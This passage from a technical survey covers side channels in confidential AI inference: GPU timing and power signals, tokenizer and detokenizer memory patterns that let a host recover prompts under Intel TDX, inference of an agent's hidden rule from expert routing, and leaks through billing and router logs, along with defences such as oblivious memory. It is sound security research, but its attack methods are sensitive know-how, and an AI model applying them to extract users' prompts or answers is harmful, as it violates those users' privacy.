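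Giving the GPU direct access to protected memory would hide these transfers from the host, although someone with equipment on the connection could still time them. According to release notes that Gu and colleagues cite, version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still supported only staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell.

### Inferring an answer's length from a neighbouring GPU

Some attackers with much less access than the host operator can still recover lengths. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by a co-tenant who rents one GPU in a server while the victim runs a language model on another.

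Both GPUs use the CPU's memory through the same memory controller. When the victim's GPU writes to a page in that memory, the hardware looks up the page's location, and these lookups compete with the attacker's memory reads. The attacker's program repeatedly reads its own memory and times each read.

The slowdown depends mainly on how many different pages the victim writes to. The attacker's reads took 80 nanoseconds longer when a test program wrote 4 gigabytes per second across a large region, but they did not slow down when the program wrote at the same rate to a small region it kept reusing. The effect disappeared when Song and colleagues switched off the address lookups and returned when they switched them back on.

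The attack works only if the victim writes steadily to CPU memory. This happens when a model is too big for its GPU and the server keeps part of it in CPU memory. The attacker's reads slow down when an answer begins and recover when it ends. The attacker can estimate the number of tokens from the time in between.

Song and colleagues calibrated the attack on one run of the victim's program and tested it on a new run. They scored it by rank correlation, which is 1 when the estimates rank the answers by length in exactly the right order. The score was 0.99 when they fixed the answer lengths and at least 0.95 for all five models, which had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. When they let a model end its own answers, up to 256 tokens, the score fell to 0.71–0.80.

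Those scores leave out runs in which the attack couldn't separate one request from the next. On the three larger models, it managed to do so in six of nine new runs. It needed gaps of about two seconds between requests, which merged when the gaps were one second or less. In a test of 60 requests where two answers overlapped throughout, the attack found only two periods of activity. On most models, it also sorted answers into short, medium and long no better than a simple measure of how busy the GPU was.

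#### Detecting refusals

The same signal can suggest that a model refused a request if its refusals are shorter than its answers. Song and colleagues measured how well the signal identifies refusals using balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on refusals and on ordinary answers. Guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Result on new runs |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 95.5% in one run with 44 prompts |
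| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 65% and 82% in two runs; a third run failed |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | No better than guessing in one run; two others failed |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Nothing to detect, because it refused only 2 of 22 prompts |

The attack worked best on the smallest model. It failed on Llama even though Llama's answers took 90 to 120 seconds longer than its refusals, so a large difference in length isn't enough for the attack to work.

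#### Production systems and confidential mode

The attack also failed on a more realistic system that combined vLLM with LMCache, a program that stores a model's intermediate values in CPU memory. Song and colleagues tried four configurations and scored how well the attacker could tell an active model from an idle one in each. Every score was between 0.495 and 0.497, where 0.5 is guessing. The system's writes peaked at 8.47 gigabytes per second but came in bursts of about 16 milliseconds. In separate tests with artificial traffic, the researchers found no signal when the average rate was below about 2 gigabytes per second.

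Short bursts may explain the failure, but the successful attacks ran on a different server, so the hardware may also have mattered.

Song and colleagues report no test in confidential mode, where the signal would probably be weaker for two reasons. First, ordinary transfers through a staging buffer produced no signal in their experiments, perhaps because such a buffer reuses a small region of memory. Second, one of their successful targets streamed about 58 gigabytes of weights per second from CPU memory, while Asad and Grunseid measured only about 10 gigabytes per second for encrypted transfers to a GPU. A service that depended on such streaming would be very slow in confidential mode. Direct access to protected memory could remove both obstacles.

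A host operator could improve on the attack. It knows when each request arrives, so it could avoid the separation problem that spoiled a third of the runs. It could also keep other work off the server and put its measuring program on the right memory controller. But packet timing usually reveals the answer's duration anyway, so the memory signal would be most useful against a service that disguises the end of its answers.

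The most effective defence is for the operator to put customers on separate memory controllers, which reduced the slowdown from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. This protects customers from each other if the operator is honest. A service can also defend itself by constantly writing across a 256-megabyte region. In a test with artificial traffic, an attacker trying to tell two workloads apart was 96% accurate without this defence and 47% accurate with it, about the same as guessing. Song and colleagues did not measure how much the constant writing would slow a real service.

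### Token counts from a shared driver

*PAGE404* describes an attack that uses delays in software rather than in memory. It targets NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU that can use each other's memory. After the GPU has used a page of CPU memory enough times (256 by default), the driver moves the page to GPU memory. Two customers with separate partitions of the GPU can share this driver. The attacker repeatedly triggers and times moves of its own pages, and a slow move suggests that the driver is busy with the victim.

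To estimate token counts, Nazaraliyev and colleagues gave 20 prompts to Gemma 3 1B, a small model, one at a time. They fitted a straight line relating the number of tokens to when the model's program finished, then tested it on the fifth of the recordings they had held back. The line had an R-squared of 0.92 and was off by 4.6 tokens on average. The count includes both the prompt and the answer, although generating the answer takes most of the time.

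This is far from an attack on a live chat service, because it relied mainly on a pattern in the delays when the model's program shut down. A chat service normally keeps its program running between requests, so it wouldn't produce that pattern after each answer.

The method was better at recognising models, picking the right one out of 20 with up to 94% accuracy, largely from activity as the program started. Accuracy was still 72% after training at one cloud provider and testing at another.

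NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers don't share the NVLink connection. The researchers reply that the attack doesn't require customers to share the connection.

*PAGE404* tested its attack in ordinary containers, not confidential virtual machines. A confidential virtual machine has its own driver and a whole GPU, so the attack would have no shared driver to measure. On an unprotected server, the host operator could record the driver's activity directly, without timing anything. The operator loses that access in confidential mode, so *PAGE404* is weak evidence about what a host operator can learn from a protected service.

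### Models whose activity depends on the text

In the attacks on answer length, GPU activity reveals how much text the model processes. In a mixture-of-experts model, GPU activity can also depend on the text's content. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has 36 layers with 128 experts each and uses four experts per layer for each token.

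A layer assigns every token the same number of experts, but tokens can share them. If a layer assigns four experts to each of 32 tokens, the GPU runs four experts when all the tokens share the same ones, and 128 when no tokens share any. Some software runs each assigned expert as a separate job, so running 128 takes longer than running four, even though the prompt is the same length.

Fu and colleagues used this effect to identify a hidden instruction. They gave an AI agent one of two rules, either to ask the user before a consequential action or to act first. The rules were the same length, and the model processed them before the measurements began. The GPU then processed the same task in each case, but the model chose different experts because its intermediate values for each token depend on the preceding text.

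The attacker ran a tiny program on the same GPU and timed it to measure how long the model kept the GPU busy. In the main test, the attacker identified which of two rules the agent was following with 94.2% balanced accuracy. Accuracy was still 88.8% on tasks where both rules led to the same decision, so the attacker could learn something from the timing that the agent's visible behaviour did not show.

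An earlier test with 24 tasks helps explain why. On every task, the rule that used more distinct experts was also slower. Requests with the ask-first rule finished 83 milliseconds sooner on average.

The conditions favored the attacker, which knew both possible rules, the exact tasks and the order of the requests, while no other customer was using that part of the GPU. Its measurements also raised the agent's typical response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator would probably notice. When it measured less often, response time was still 3.8 seconds and accuracy fell to 62.5%.

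How much leaks also depends on the serving software. Faster serving programs combine the chosen experts into a fixed sequence of jobs. Fu and colleagues recorded 360 decode steps in vLLM, and all of them launched the same sequence of 216 jobs. This suggests that a production service would leak less, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because the attack measured prefill rather than decode, and a fixed sequence of jobs can still vary in duration.

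Fu and colleagues did not test confidential mode. Their attacker had to share the victim's GPU, which confidential mode prevents by assigning the whole GPU to one virtual machine. But in the 24-task test, the attack relied only on how long the GPU was busy. A host operator could estimate that duration from the time to first token without slowing the agent down. A difference of 83 milliseconds might be measurable on a quiet server, though variation in queueing time would easily hide it.

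#### Measuring the choice of experts through power

Fu and colleagues also tested whether power consumption could reveal the rule. They recorded which experts gpt-oss-120b used and reduced each recording to 144 counts, four for each layer. A programmable chip then replayed the counts as bursts of electrical activity while a probe measured the chip's power.

When the attack averaged measurements over five requests, it identified the rule in all 36 cases in one set of tests and in 27 of 36 in another. Keeping the chip's activity constant reduced the attack's accuracy to about the level of guessing, but more than doubled the number of clock cycles in which the chip was active.

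In the experiment, even a rough summary of the expert choices was enough to identify the rule. This doesn't show that a power meter can extract such a summary from a real GPU, which runs thousands of operations at once and may process many customers' tokens together.

MoEcho (2025), an earlier attack that Fu and colleagues cite, went further and recovered information about users' prompts and answers from expert activity. It relied on the CPU's cache and GPU performance counters. Confidential mode switches off those counters, so the GPU part of the attack would not work as published.

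Large services often spread a model's experts across several GPUs. Each GPU's workload then depends partly on how many tokens are routed to its experts, and encrypting the traffic between GPUs doesn't hide how much power each one draws. An operator who measures each GPU's power might see work shift between GPUs as the text changes. Fu and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and large batches would probably average out most of the differences between individual prompts.

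## Memory access patterns that reveal the prompt itself

The tokenizer's memory accesses can reveal the actual words of a text to the host operator, even though the processor encrypts that memory. A model's choice of experts gives the operator only indirect clues about the text.

### Why a table lookup reveals a word

Encryption hides what a memory location contains, but not the fact that a program has just read it. This is a problem for tokenizers because they look up pieces of the prompt in a table, and anyone can download the table that a public model such as Llama uses.

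*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) illustrates the leak with the words "Hello World". The tokenizer divides its vocabulary into thousands of short lists, and a public formula determines which list to search for each piece of text. For "Hello", the formula gives list 2,813. The tokenizer reads the first entry, "PAINT", then the second, "Hello", and stops at the match. For " World", it goes to list 3,642 and reads " Gener" and "thereum" before it finds " World".

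Someone who can see only the locations would see two reads followed by three. If they know which entry is at each location, they can identify "Hello" and then "World" from the last read in each group, without decrypting anything.

Real records contain extra lookups, because the tokenizer looks up many fragments before it produces the final tokens. For a prompt that begins "Please reverse", one tokenizer also looked up "le", "ea", "rev" and "verse". The full prompt still appeared in order among the lookups, and a language model can extract it.

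### Recovering prompts on Intel TDX

Hornetz and colleagues acted as a malicious host. Intel TDX stops the host from reading a confidential virtual machine's memory or editing its page tables. But the host can still block a page and detect the next access to it, because tasks such as moving the virtual machine to another server require this control. This lets the host locate an access to within 4,096 bytes. Effects in the processor's cache narrow the location to 64 bytes, roughly the size of one table entry.

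The researchers tested the attack on 500 one-sentence questions from a public dataset. The victim program processed each question only once. They scored each recovered prompt by its similarity to the original:

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed) / (length of the longer text).

A typical error turned "Rosewood Ave." into "Rosewood Ave/". That is one edit in 13 characters, or 92% similarity, close to the average score. In a second test, the prompts were 500 invented customer profiles with names, addresses and card details.

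| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity, 500 questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 | 316 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 | 14 |
| Profiles with card number, expiry date and security code all correct | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with the US Social Security number correct | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Average time to tokenize a question under observation | 62 milliseconds | 346 milliseconds |

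A user would barely notice such a delay. The profile results are also conservative, because the researchers searched the raw record for each detail without using a language model to clean it up.

### How far the result extends

Hornetz and colleagues attacked llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models, in a virtual machine with a single processor core. Everything ran on the CPU, but moving the model to a GPU would not stop the attack, because the tokenizer normally stays on the CPU. A busy server is harder to attack, since several cores may tokenize different customers' prompts at once and the operator would have to separate the overlapping records. The researchers did not test this case.

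Lee and colleagues explain that the tokenizer in Hugging Face's software library, which many GPU services use, also reads memory locations that depend on the text. They analysed this leak and built a defence against it, but did not attack a live service.

The operator also has to prepare by locating the table in memory. Llama's table was spread across 2,175 pages, and finding each page took about 10 seconds, or six hours in total. The service ran about ten times slower during the search, which its provider might notice. The table then stays in place until the program restarts. The scores above apply only if this preparation has succeeded, though it was nearly 100% accurate when the researchers tested it separately. They also outline a way to cut the preparatory prompts from about 4,000 to about 120.

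The attack as published requires the attacker to know the model's vocabulary. A secret vocabulary would stop it, but companies that customise a public model usually keep the original vocabulary, so encrypting the custom weights does not prevent the attack.

In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel and six companies interested in private inference, including Apple, Anthropic and OpenAI. Intel replied in April 2026, in a notice also titled *TDXRay*, that developers can prevent such attacks by following its side-channel guidance in the software they run inside the TEE. AMD responded in May, in a notice with the same title, that the techniques fall outside SEV-SNP's threat model and reveal no new vulnerability in its products. AMD advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

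Neither company disputes the measurements. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues confirm on the project's website that their techniques rely on features specific to Intel hardware. But AMD's threat model also allows the host to monitor which pages a virtual machine uses, so a tokenizer on an AMD server could leak through other techniques. In their replies, both companies leave the problem to whoever writes the AI service. Users can't learn from attestation alone whether the tokenizer has any protection, so someone has to inspect the attested code.

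### Recovering the answer

A detokenizer uses a similar table to turn the model's answer from token numbers back into text. It reads the table entry for each number, so the memory locations it reads depend on the answer.

Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, used this to reconstruct answers. In their experiments, the victim ran a model outside a TEE on a personal computer, and the attacker was an ordinary program without administrator rights that shared a processor core with the model.

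This attacker sees much less than a host operator can, only which of 64 parts of a small cache the detokenizer has used. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a single observation only narrows a token down to about 2,000 candidates. The researchers therefore trained a language model to find sensible text that fits the whole sequence of observations, as in the token-length attack of 2024.

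Another language model judged whether each reconstruction meant the same as the original. For the first 32 tokens of general chat answers, the success rate ranged from 25.5% to 61.6%, depending on the model, computer and software. The judge was lenient enough to accept a reconstruction about "Cyanobacteria and fungi" when the original was about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome, apparently because both went on to mention shared symptoms such as fatigue. Someone using that reconstruction to learn about a user's health would have missed the diagnosis.

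Most of the tests also matched separately recorded cache measurements to existing text. When the researchers attacked OpenClaw, a popular AI agent program, while it was running, the success rate was 30%, compared with 62% in the equivalent controlled test.

A host operator could probably identify tokens more precisely. Hornetz and colleagues point out that each entry in llama.cpp's output table is 40 bytes, so an observer who can see which 64-byte blocks are read, and when a read crosses into the next block, could identify the exact token under ideal conditions. They expect detokenization inside TDX to leak about as much as tokenization, but they did not try the attack.

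### Oblivious memory

Randomizing the table's layout would make the operator's preparation harder, but if the new layout stays fixed, the operator can learn it by sending more prompts. Oblivious memory protects better because the locations a program reads no longer depend on the data it needs.

The simplest version reads the entire table for every lookup. Llama 3.1's vocabulary and merge tables have about 408,000 entries, and Lee and colleagues' measurements imply about 19,200 lookups for a 6,000-byte prompt like the hospital letter. Tokenizing the letter this way would take almost 8 billion reads.

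Square-root oblivious memory needs far fewer reads. It shuffles the table into a secret order, together with some dummy entries, and keeps a short private list of the entries it has already fetched. Suppose the prompt is "Hello Hello", and each word takes one lookup. For the first "Hello", the tokenizer searches its private list, doesn't find the word, and fetches it from location 71. For the second, the word is already in the list, so the tokenizer fetches a dummy from location 12 instead. It searches the whole list each time, so the search doesn't reveal whether the word was there. The operator sees two reads from random-looking locations, just as it would for "Hello World".

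This method is slow because the tokenizer has to reshuffle the table regularly, since using a location twice would reveal a repetition. The standard design reshuffles a table of N entries after every √N lookups. For Llama 3.1, that is every 639 lookups, or about 30 times for the hospital letter. Lee and colleagues found that this made the tokenizer 114 times slower.

Another design arranges the entries in a tree and reads a whole path through it for each lookup. Hornetz and colleagues found that lookups took 53 to 369 times as long with this design. They still considered the slowdown acceptable because a lookup took only microseconds, much less time than running the model. But when Lee and colleagues measured a complete service, their own version of the tree design slowed the tokenizer 19-fold and made the time to first token 3.1 times as long on average, and up to 5.1 times.

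#### How OTRO reduces the cost

A tokenizer only reads its tables, so Lee and colleagues' system, OTRO, can keep many copies of them, each shuffled into a different secret order. When one copy needs reshuffling, the tokenizer switches to the next while OTRO reshuffles the first in the background. For Llama 3.1, OTRO keeps 29 copies.

It also allows a much longer private list, so each copy can serve 16,000 lookups instead of 639. The hospital letter would use up one copy and a small part of another. For longer prompts, OTRO sends the first part to the GPU as soon as it is ready and tokenizes the next part during prefill, which gives the copies more time to reshuffle.

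Lee and colleagues tested OTRO on a TDX server with an H100 GPU. With prompts of 2,000 words, the first token took 1.8 to 2.1 times as long as with the ordinary tokenizer on three of the four models. This was the worst case for those models, but the total wait was only about 0.26 seconds. At 100,000 words, OTRO was 2% to 4% faster. Part of this gain comes from overlapping tokenization with prefill, which the ordinary version did not do, so the result doesn't show that oblivious memory adds no delay.

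The fourth model, Gemma 3 4B, processes prompts so quickly that the copies can't reshuffle in time, so it took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long even with very long prompts. OTRO's copies also occupy 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes of memory, which is small for an AI server. Protecting the detokenizer is much easier because the model generates tokens slowly enough to leave time for each lookup, and doing so changed the time per output token by less than 1%.

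#### What OTRO still reveals

OTRO does not hide the prompt's length. To measure how much this matters, Lee and colleagues took 20,000 real prompts and assumed that the operator had the full list and wanted to know which one a user had sent. Identifying one prompt out of 20,000 takes

log₂ 20,000 ≈ 14.3 bits

of information. The length in bytes supplied 8.75 bits on average, which left the operator with the equivalent of about 46 equally likely prompts.

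Knowing the exact number of lookups would have reduced this to about three, so OTRO adds dummy lookups to round the number up. This cuts the extra information from 3.94 bits to 0.01. The dummy lookups take at most 92 milliseconds, and much of that time can overlap with prefill.

Long prompts are easier to identify because few others have the same length. For prompts over 500 bytes, length alone narrowed the candidates to the equivalent of about two. If the hospital letter were on the operator's list, OTRO would do little to hide which document the user sent unless the service also padded its length. In ordinary use, the operator has no such list and would learn only that someone sent about 6,000 bytes.

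OTRO also leaves part of the tokenizer unprotected. While the tokenizer merges the pieces of a word, it stores them in a small area of memory, and its accesses to that area can reveal at most the word's length and its number of tokens. The prompt's length reveals only the totals, not the values for each word, although Lee and colleagues argue that it already gives this information away. The 2024 attack reconstructed sentences from a sequence of token lengths. This leak is probably much coarser, because the pieces of most words fit into a few 64-byte blocks, but Lee and colleagues' test with 20,000 prompts did not measure it.

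### Whether inference is independent of the data

Tinfoil, which sells inference inside TEEs, is less concerned about side channels. Its *Understanding Confidential Computing* acknowledges that TEEs can leak information through timing, power and access patterns. It argues that this has "minimal impact" on AI inference because inference follows "predictable, data-independent execution paths" and accesses memory in the same regular way whatever the input.

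For a whole service's memory access patterns to be independent of the prompt, the model would have to do the same arithmetic for every token and run for the same number of steps on every request. The programs around the model would also have to behave the same way for every text.

| Kind of model | Same arithmetic for every token? | Same number of steps? | Same behaviour around the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
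| Dense chat model | Yes | No | No, with an ordinary tokenizer |
| Mixture-of-experts chat model | Same amount, but with different weights | No | No, with an ordinary tokenizer |
| Chat model that skips inactive neurons | No | No | No, with an ordinary tokenizer |
| Dense classifier with a fixed number of numerical inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes, if preparing the input takes the same steps every time |

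#### Arithmetic

Tinfoil's argument works best for the arithmetic in dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Lee and colleagues likewise contrast the tokenizer with the model, where matrix multiplication dominates and the program doesn't branch. The work per token increases with the number of earlier tokens, but the increase doesn't depend on their content.

Mixture-of-experts models use different weights for different tokens, so an observer who can see which weights are in use may learn something about the prompt. Mixture-of-experts has been the leading design for frontier models since the start of 2025, according to *Patterns behind Chaos* (2025), a study of how such models move data.

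The software that runs the model can also make the arithmetic vary. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on PowerInfer, a program that saves time by skipping inactive neurons, meaning units of the network that would contribute nothing to the result. In the models studied, the average neuron was active for 1.5% to 25.7% of tokens. PowerInfer reads certain weights only for the active neurons, so its memory accesses depend on the text.

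The attack ran against a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX. The host monitored 100 neurons and recorded only whether the program read each one's weights. This can be enough to identify a token because 17 independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, could distinguish 2¹⁷ = 131,072 tokens. Each real neuron provides less information than one of these facts, since most neurons are usually inactive. The attacker used its own copy of the model to find likely words that would produce the same pattern.

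Jo and colleagues recovered both prompts and answers with BLEU scores above 0.95. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and a score of 1 is a perfect match. The attack slowed the service by 3.7% to 7.2%. Unlike the tokenizer attack, it worked on a virtual machine with several processor cores and did not require the operator to send any prompts. It still worked when the service had customised a public model with private weights, although the host then had to monitor 400 neurons.

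The attacker needs a copy of the underlying model, and the service has to run on a CPU with software that skips neurons. Lee and colleagues note that in confidential mode the host cannot see which locations a GPU accesses in its own memory, so the same method would not work on a model held entirely in GPU memory.

#### Number of steps

The number of steps an ordinary chat model takes varies because it stops when the answer is complete. Speculative decoding adds more variation. Padding every answer to a fixed length would waste a lot of GPU time. A classifier that takes a fixed number of inputs and returns one result avoids this variation.

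#### The programs around the model

The tokenizer is the clearest counterexample to Tinfoil's argument, because it leaks the prompt even if the model is dense and runs entirely on a GPU. Oblivious memory can prevent this leak, but only if the service includes it.

*What About Side-Channels?* (Drean, 2025), by Tinfoil's co-founder, makes a more careful case than the company's documentation. Drean accepts that customers' requests are exposed on the CPU, which is easier to attack than the GPU. Tinfoil runs only its own code on dedicated machines and does not let users run programs there, which removes the threat from co-tenants but not from the host operator.

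Drean also argues that an attacker would need thousands of samples to learn anything meaningful from a request, while each request is processed and then discarded. But Hornetz and colleagues recovered each prompt from a single observation. They needed thousands of prompts to prepare the attack, but these were the attacker's own. Limiting how many prompts a customer can send would slow this preparation, and restarting the tokenizer often would force the attacker to repeat it. Neither would protect a user whose prompt arrived after the preparation was complete.

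Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* is also more cautious than the documentation, listing side-channel attacks among the threats the service does not protect against. But it describes what memory access patterns could reveal as "metadata", whereas Hornetz and colleagues recovered the prompts themselves.

In a post last updated in May 2026, Drean describes a possible future step: extending attestation to the host's software, so that users could check that the operator was not running attack code. This would stop most software attacks, including the one on the tokenizer, but an operator who tampered with the hardware might still be able to forge the attestation.

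## Token counts, bills and routing records

An operator can usually only estimate the hospital letter's length from packets or GPU activity. But a service that charges by the token needs the exact counts, here 1,500 tokens in and 400 out, and often stores them with the customer's account. Anyone with access to the billing system can read them without attacking the hardware.

Such a record can also undo other defences. Padding the letter to 2,048 tokens hides its length from someone watching the network, but anyone who can read the usage log can still see the true count of 1,500.

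### Three ways to charge

A host operator that rents out whole machines by the hour has no billing reason to count tokens. Tinfoil sells inference and also rents out protected containers. For these containers, Tinfoil's *Privacy Policy* (2026) lists details such as the name, software image, web domain and hardware configuration, but nothing about individual prompts. The host operator can still observe network packets and power use, and a container's name or domain could reveal its purpose.

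Most inference services charge by the token rather than by the hour, partly because it pays better. Spectro Cloud, a vendor with an interest in the matter, cites NVIDIA figures in which a GPU earns roughly ten times as much by the token, though NVIDIA calls the figures illustrative. DigitalOcean's *Serverless Inference Metrics* describes a typical record for an ordinary cloud service, which lists each request's model, input and output token counts, and cost.

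A meter inside the TEE could keep each request's token counts there and release only a total for each billing period. Tinfoil counts tokens in an attested gateway, but the company still receives the token counts, model name and time of every request.

| Arrangement | Billing record of the hospital letter | What the customer pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Machine rented by the hour | None | Hours of use |
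| Gateway charging per token | Account, model, 14:02:07, 1,500 tokens in, 400 out | Each request |
| Meter in the TEE that releases monthly totals | None outside the TEE | For example, 1.4 million tokens in and 250,000 out |

Totals hide the figures for a single request only if they include enough other requests. If the account sent 800 requests that month, the totals in the table give the operator an average and almost no information about the letter, but if the letter was the only request, the totals are its exact figures. An operator who can check the running total at any moment can also work out the figure for one request by subtracting the total before it from the total after it, so the meter has to report on a fixed schedule.

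Keeping token counts for a month is a problem for the provider, because counts held only in the TEE's memory are lost when the machine restarts. Storing them on the host's disk lets a dishonest host restore an old copy. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for verifiable token bills, assumes a mechanism that detects such rollbacks.

Releasing only the charge hides a little more than releasing the token counts. At illustrative prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the letter costs 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 cents. A request with 2,500 input tokens and 200 output tokens costs the same. But an operator who saw about 6,000 bytes arrive could rule out the longer prompt.

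Some metering counts requests instead of tokens. LiteLLM makes gateway software that companies run themselves. According to LiteLLM's *Billable Request Metering*, the software sends LiteLLM the number of requests, along with details such as the model and whether the requests succeeded, but no prompts or customer keys. The company running the gateway can still keep a much more detailed log.

### Charges that reveal more than length

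Modern bills divide tokens into several kinds. The receipts Du and colleagues propose have five counts for each call: prompt tokens processed, tokens read from the cache, tokens written to it, reasoning tokens and output tokens. *AI token usage (proto)*, a draft usage record for the gateway software Envoy, also covers prompt tokens that come from using tools.

Cached tokens cost less than new ones, with discounts of up to 95% at OpenAI. For the follow-up question about the hospital letter, the bill might list 1,900 cached tokens and 25 new ones, so the operator can tell that the conversation is continuing without having to infer it from packets. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* describes the same split for a coding assistant, where users pay the full rate only for what changed.

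The cached-token count can also link people. If a company's staff share a cache and an employee's first request shows 1,500 cached tokens, someone else at the company has probably sent the same document.

Tinfoil avoided this by neither reporting nor discounting cache hits until July 2026, when it introduced cached-token prices. Verma and Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Architecting secure prompt caching*, call caching "privacy's natural enemy" and point out a danger specific to paid services. Tinfoil has to know each customer's access key to bill for tokens. If these keys alone separated customers' caches, the company could send guessed prompts under a customer's key and see which ones were answered quickly. With cached-token billing, it might not need to time the answers, since the usage record would show the hit.

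Tinfoil's software therefore creates a secret on the customer's device and encrypts it to the TEE, which uses it to keep customers' caches separate. The operator can't look in a cache without that secret. Customers who use other software and don't supply a secret are protected from each other but not from Tinfoil. The secret doesn't hide the cached-token count of a customer's own requests.

A separate count of reasoning tokens gives an observer a number they would otherwise have to estimate from the pause before the answer. A large count suggests a hard question, though some models reason longer than others.

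Tool charges can reveal what kind of help the user needed. A web search fee shows that the model looked something up, and a fee for a specialised database might reveal the subject. Tinfoil collects billing metadata when customers use its search tool, but does not collect the search terms.

### How long the records last

Providers usually keep usage records longer than the text they describe. Tinfoil keeps no API prompts or answers after it returns a response, apart from cached model state, which generally disappears within a few hours. It keeps operational logs for up to 90 days and usage metrics, including token counts and times, for as long as the account is active. Billing records typically last up to seven years, although an invoice need not list every request.

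The text of the hospital letter could therefore be gone the same afternoon, while the token count, "1,500 in, 400 out", stayed on record for years. Tinfoil says a legal order could require it to hand over usage and billing records, but not prompts. It had received no government requests for personal data by October 12, 2026.

Ordinary gateways can keep metadata longer than the text of requests and answers. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026) found that the database design for self-hosted copies of Helicone, a logging tool, sets a three-month expiry on the text but not on the metadata. The LiteLLM gateway never deletes its spending logs by default.

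### What the choice of model reveals

Chen mainly studies a field that looks harmless in such logs, the name of the model that answered. Many services use a model router, a program that reads each request and sends it to either a strong, expensive model or a weak, cheap one. It is unrelated to the router inside a mixture-of-experts model. The choice depends on the request's text, so a log of choices could reveal something about that text.

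Chen surveyed the documentation and source code of eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms. At least six (OpenRouter, LiteLLM, Kong, Cloudflare, Helicone and AWS) can record the model and the caller for each request without storing any content. OpenRouter and LiteLLM record this by default. In an OpenRouter organisation, every member can see the model, cost and timing of every other member's requests. An employer or a colleague could therefore study these records without turning on content logging.

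These systems run outside TEEs. The findings would apply to a TEE-protected service only if it also chose models based on the prompt and revealed the choice. Tinfoil's gateway uses whichever model the customer names, so it adds no such signal. If a service ran its router inside the TEE, the choice could leak through its bills, or the host operator could see which machine received the request.

#### Differences at the same length

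Chen measured the leak by running three open-source routers on about 1.7 million real requests from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of chatbot conversations. Two of the routers, RouteLLM and notdiamond-0001, weigh quality against cost, and the third labels each request by subject. Chen set the first two to send half of all non-sensitive requests to the strong model.

Sensitive requests may be shorter or longer than others, and the log often includes token counts anyway. Chen therefore compared requests of similar length, using ten length bands:

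gap = p − Σ wₖqₖ,

where p is the share of a sensitive category that goes to the strong model, wₖ is the share of that category in length band k, and qₖ is the share of non-sensitive requests in that band that go to the strong model.

RouteLLM sent 35.1% of harassment requests to the strong model, compared with 54.4% of other requests of similar length, a gap of 19.3 points. For self-harm, the gap was 18.6 points. These figures exclude prompts that appeared in the data Chen had explored beforehand. The gaps were larger in the full test set, but 61% of its harassment requests repeated a prompt from the earlier data.

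One routing decision is weak evidence of what a request contains. From the figures above, a harassment request is about 1.4 times (64.9/45.6) as likely as a comparable request to go to the weak model. If 1% of requests were harassment, seeing the weak model in the log would raise the probability that a request was harassment to about 1.4%.

The direction of the gap also varied by router. RouteLLM sent sexual requests to the strong model 10 points more often than comparable requests, while notdiamond-0001 sent them there 5 points less often. An observer therefore needs to know how the router in use behaves, which it could learn by sending test requests.

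Good routing required little of this difference between subjects. On a benchmark with known correct answers, the routers sent questions on medicine, psychology, human sexuality and law to the weak model 13 to 42 percentage points more often than other questions. A perfect router with the same budget, given advance information about where the strong model would do better, had gaps of only 1 to 11 points.

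#### Identifying frequent medical askers

Chen next tested whether a series of routing decisions could identify people who often ask about health. The attacker counted how many of each WildChat user's first 20 requests went to the strong model, then tried to use that count to separate users whose requests were at least 20% medical from users with no medical requests.

The score is the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one user at random from each group. The AUC is the probability that the attacker gives the frequent asker the higher score, with ties counting as half:

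AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½P(S₁ = S₀),

where S₁ is the frequent asker's score and S₀ the other user's. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

With RouteLLM, the attacker reached 0.71, below the study's target of 0.75. With prompt length alone, the attacker reached 0.54. With the subject-based router, the attacker reached 0.92, as expected, because the logged decision is whether the request is about health. Chen calls 0.92 an upper estimate because the study used that router's labels to help select which messages to check for medical content.

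An AUC of 0.71 would be a poor basis for accusing anyone. The test included 179 users who often made medical requests and 2,935 who made none. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an attacker who accepted a 10% false alarm rate would correctly flag about 31% of the frequent askers, or about 55 people, and wrongly flag about 294 of the other users.

Recording more routing decisions improves detection only slowly. At 50 requests, the AUC was 0.74, below the 0.90 that Chen's simulation predicted for users who differed only in what they asked about. Other habits, such as how people phrase things, probably also affect routing and make the medical signal harder to detect.

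#### Which results Chen planned in advance

Chen preregistered the main tests, fixing the questions and pass marks before seeing the results. The protocols' dates come from Chen's own private records, not an outside registry.

| Result | Finding | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, harassment and self-harm, all test data | 32 and 24 points less often to the strong model | Preregistered main tests, both passed |
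| The same, new prompts only | 19 points less often for each | Added after seeing the results |
| RouteLLM, sexual requests | 10 points more often | Preregistered secondary test; Chen had predicted a smaller gap |
| RouteLLM, medical requests | 33 points less often | Preregistered, but exploratory because the labels failed their check |
| RouteLLM, frequent medical askers | AUC 0.71 | Preregistered, missed its target; exploratory for the same reason |
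| Subject-based router, frequent medical askers | AUC 0.92 | Secondary and exploratory |

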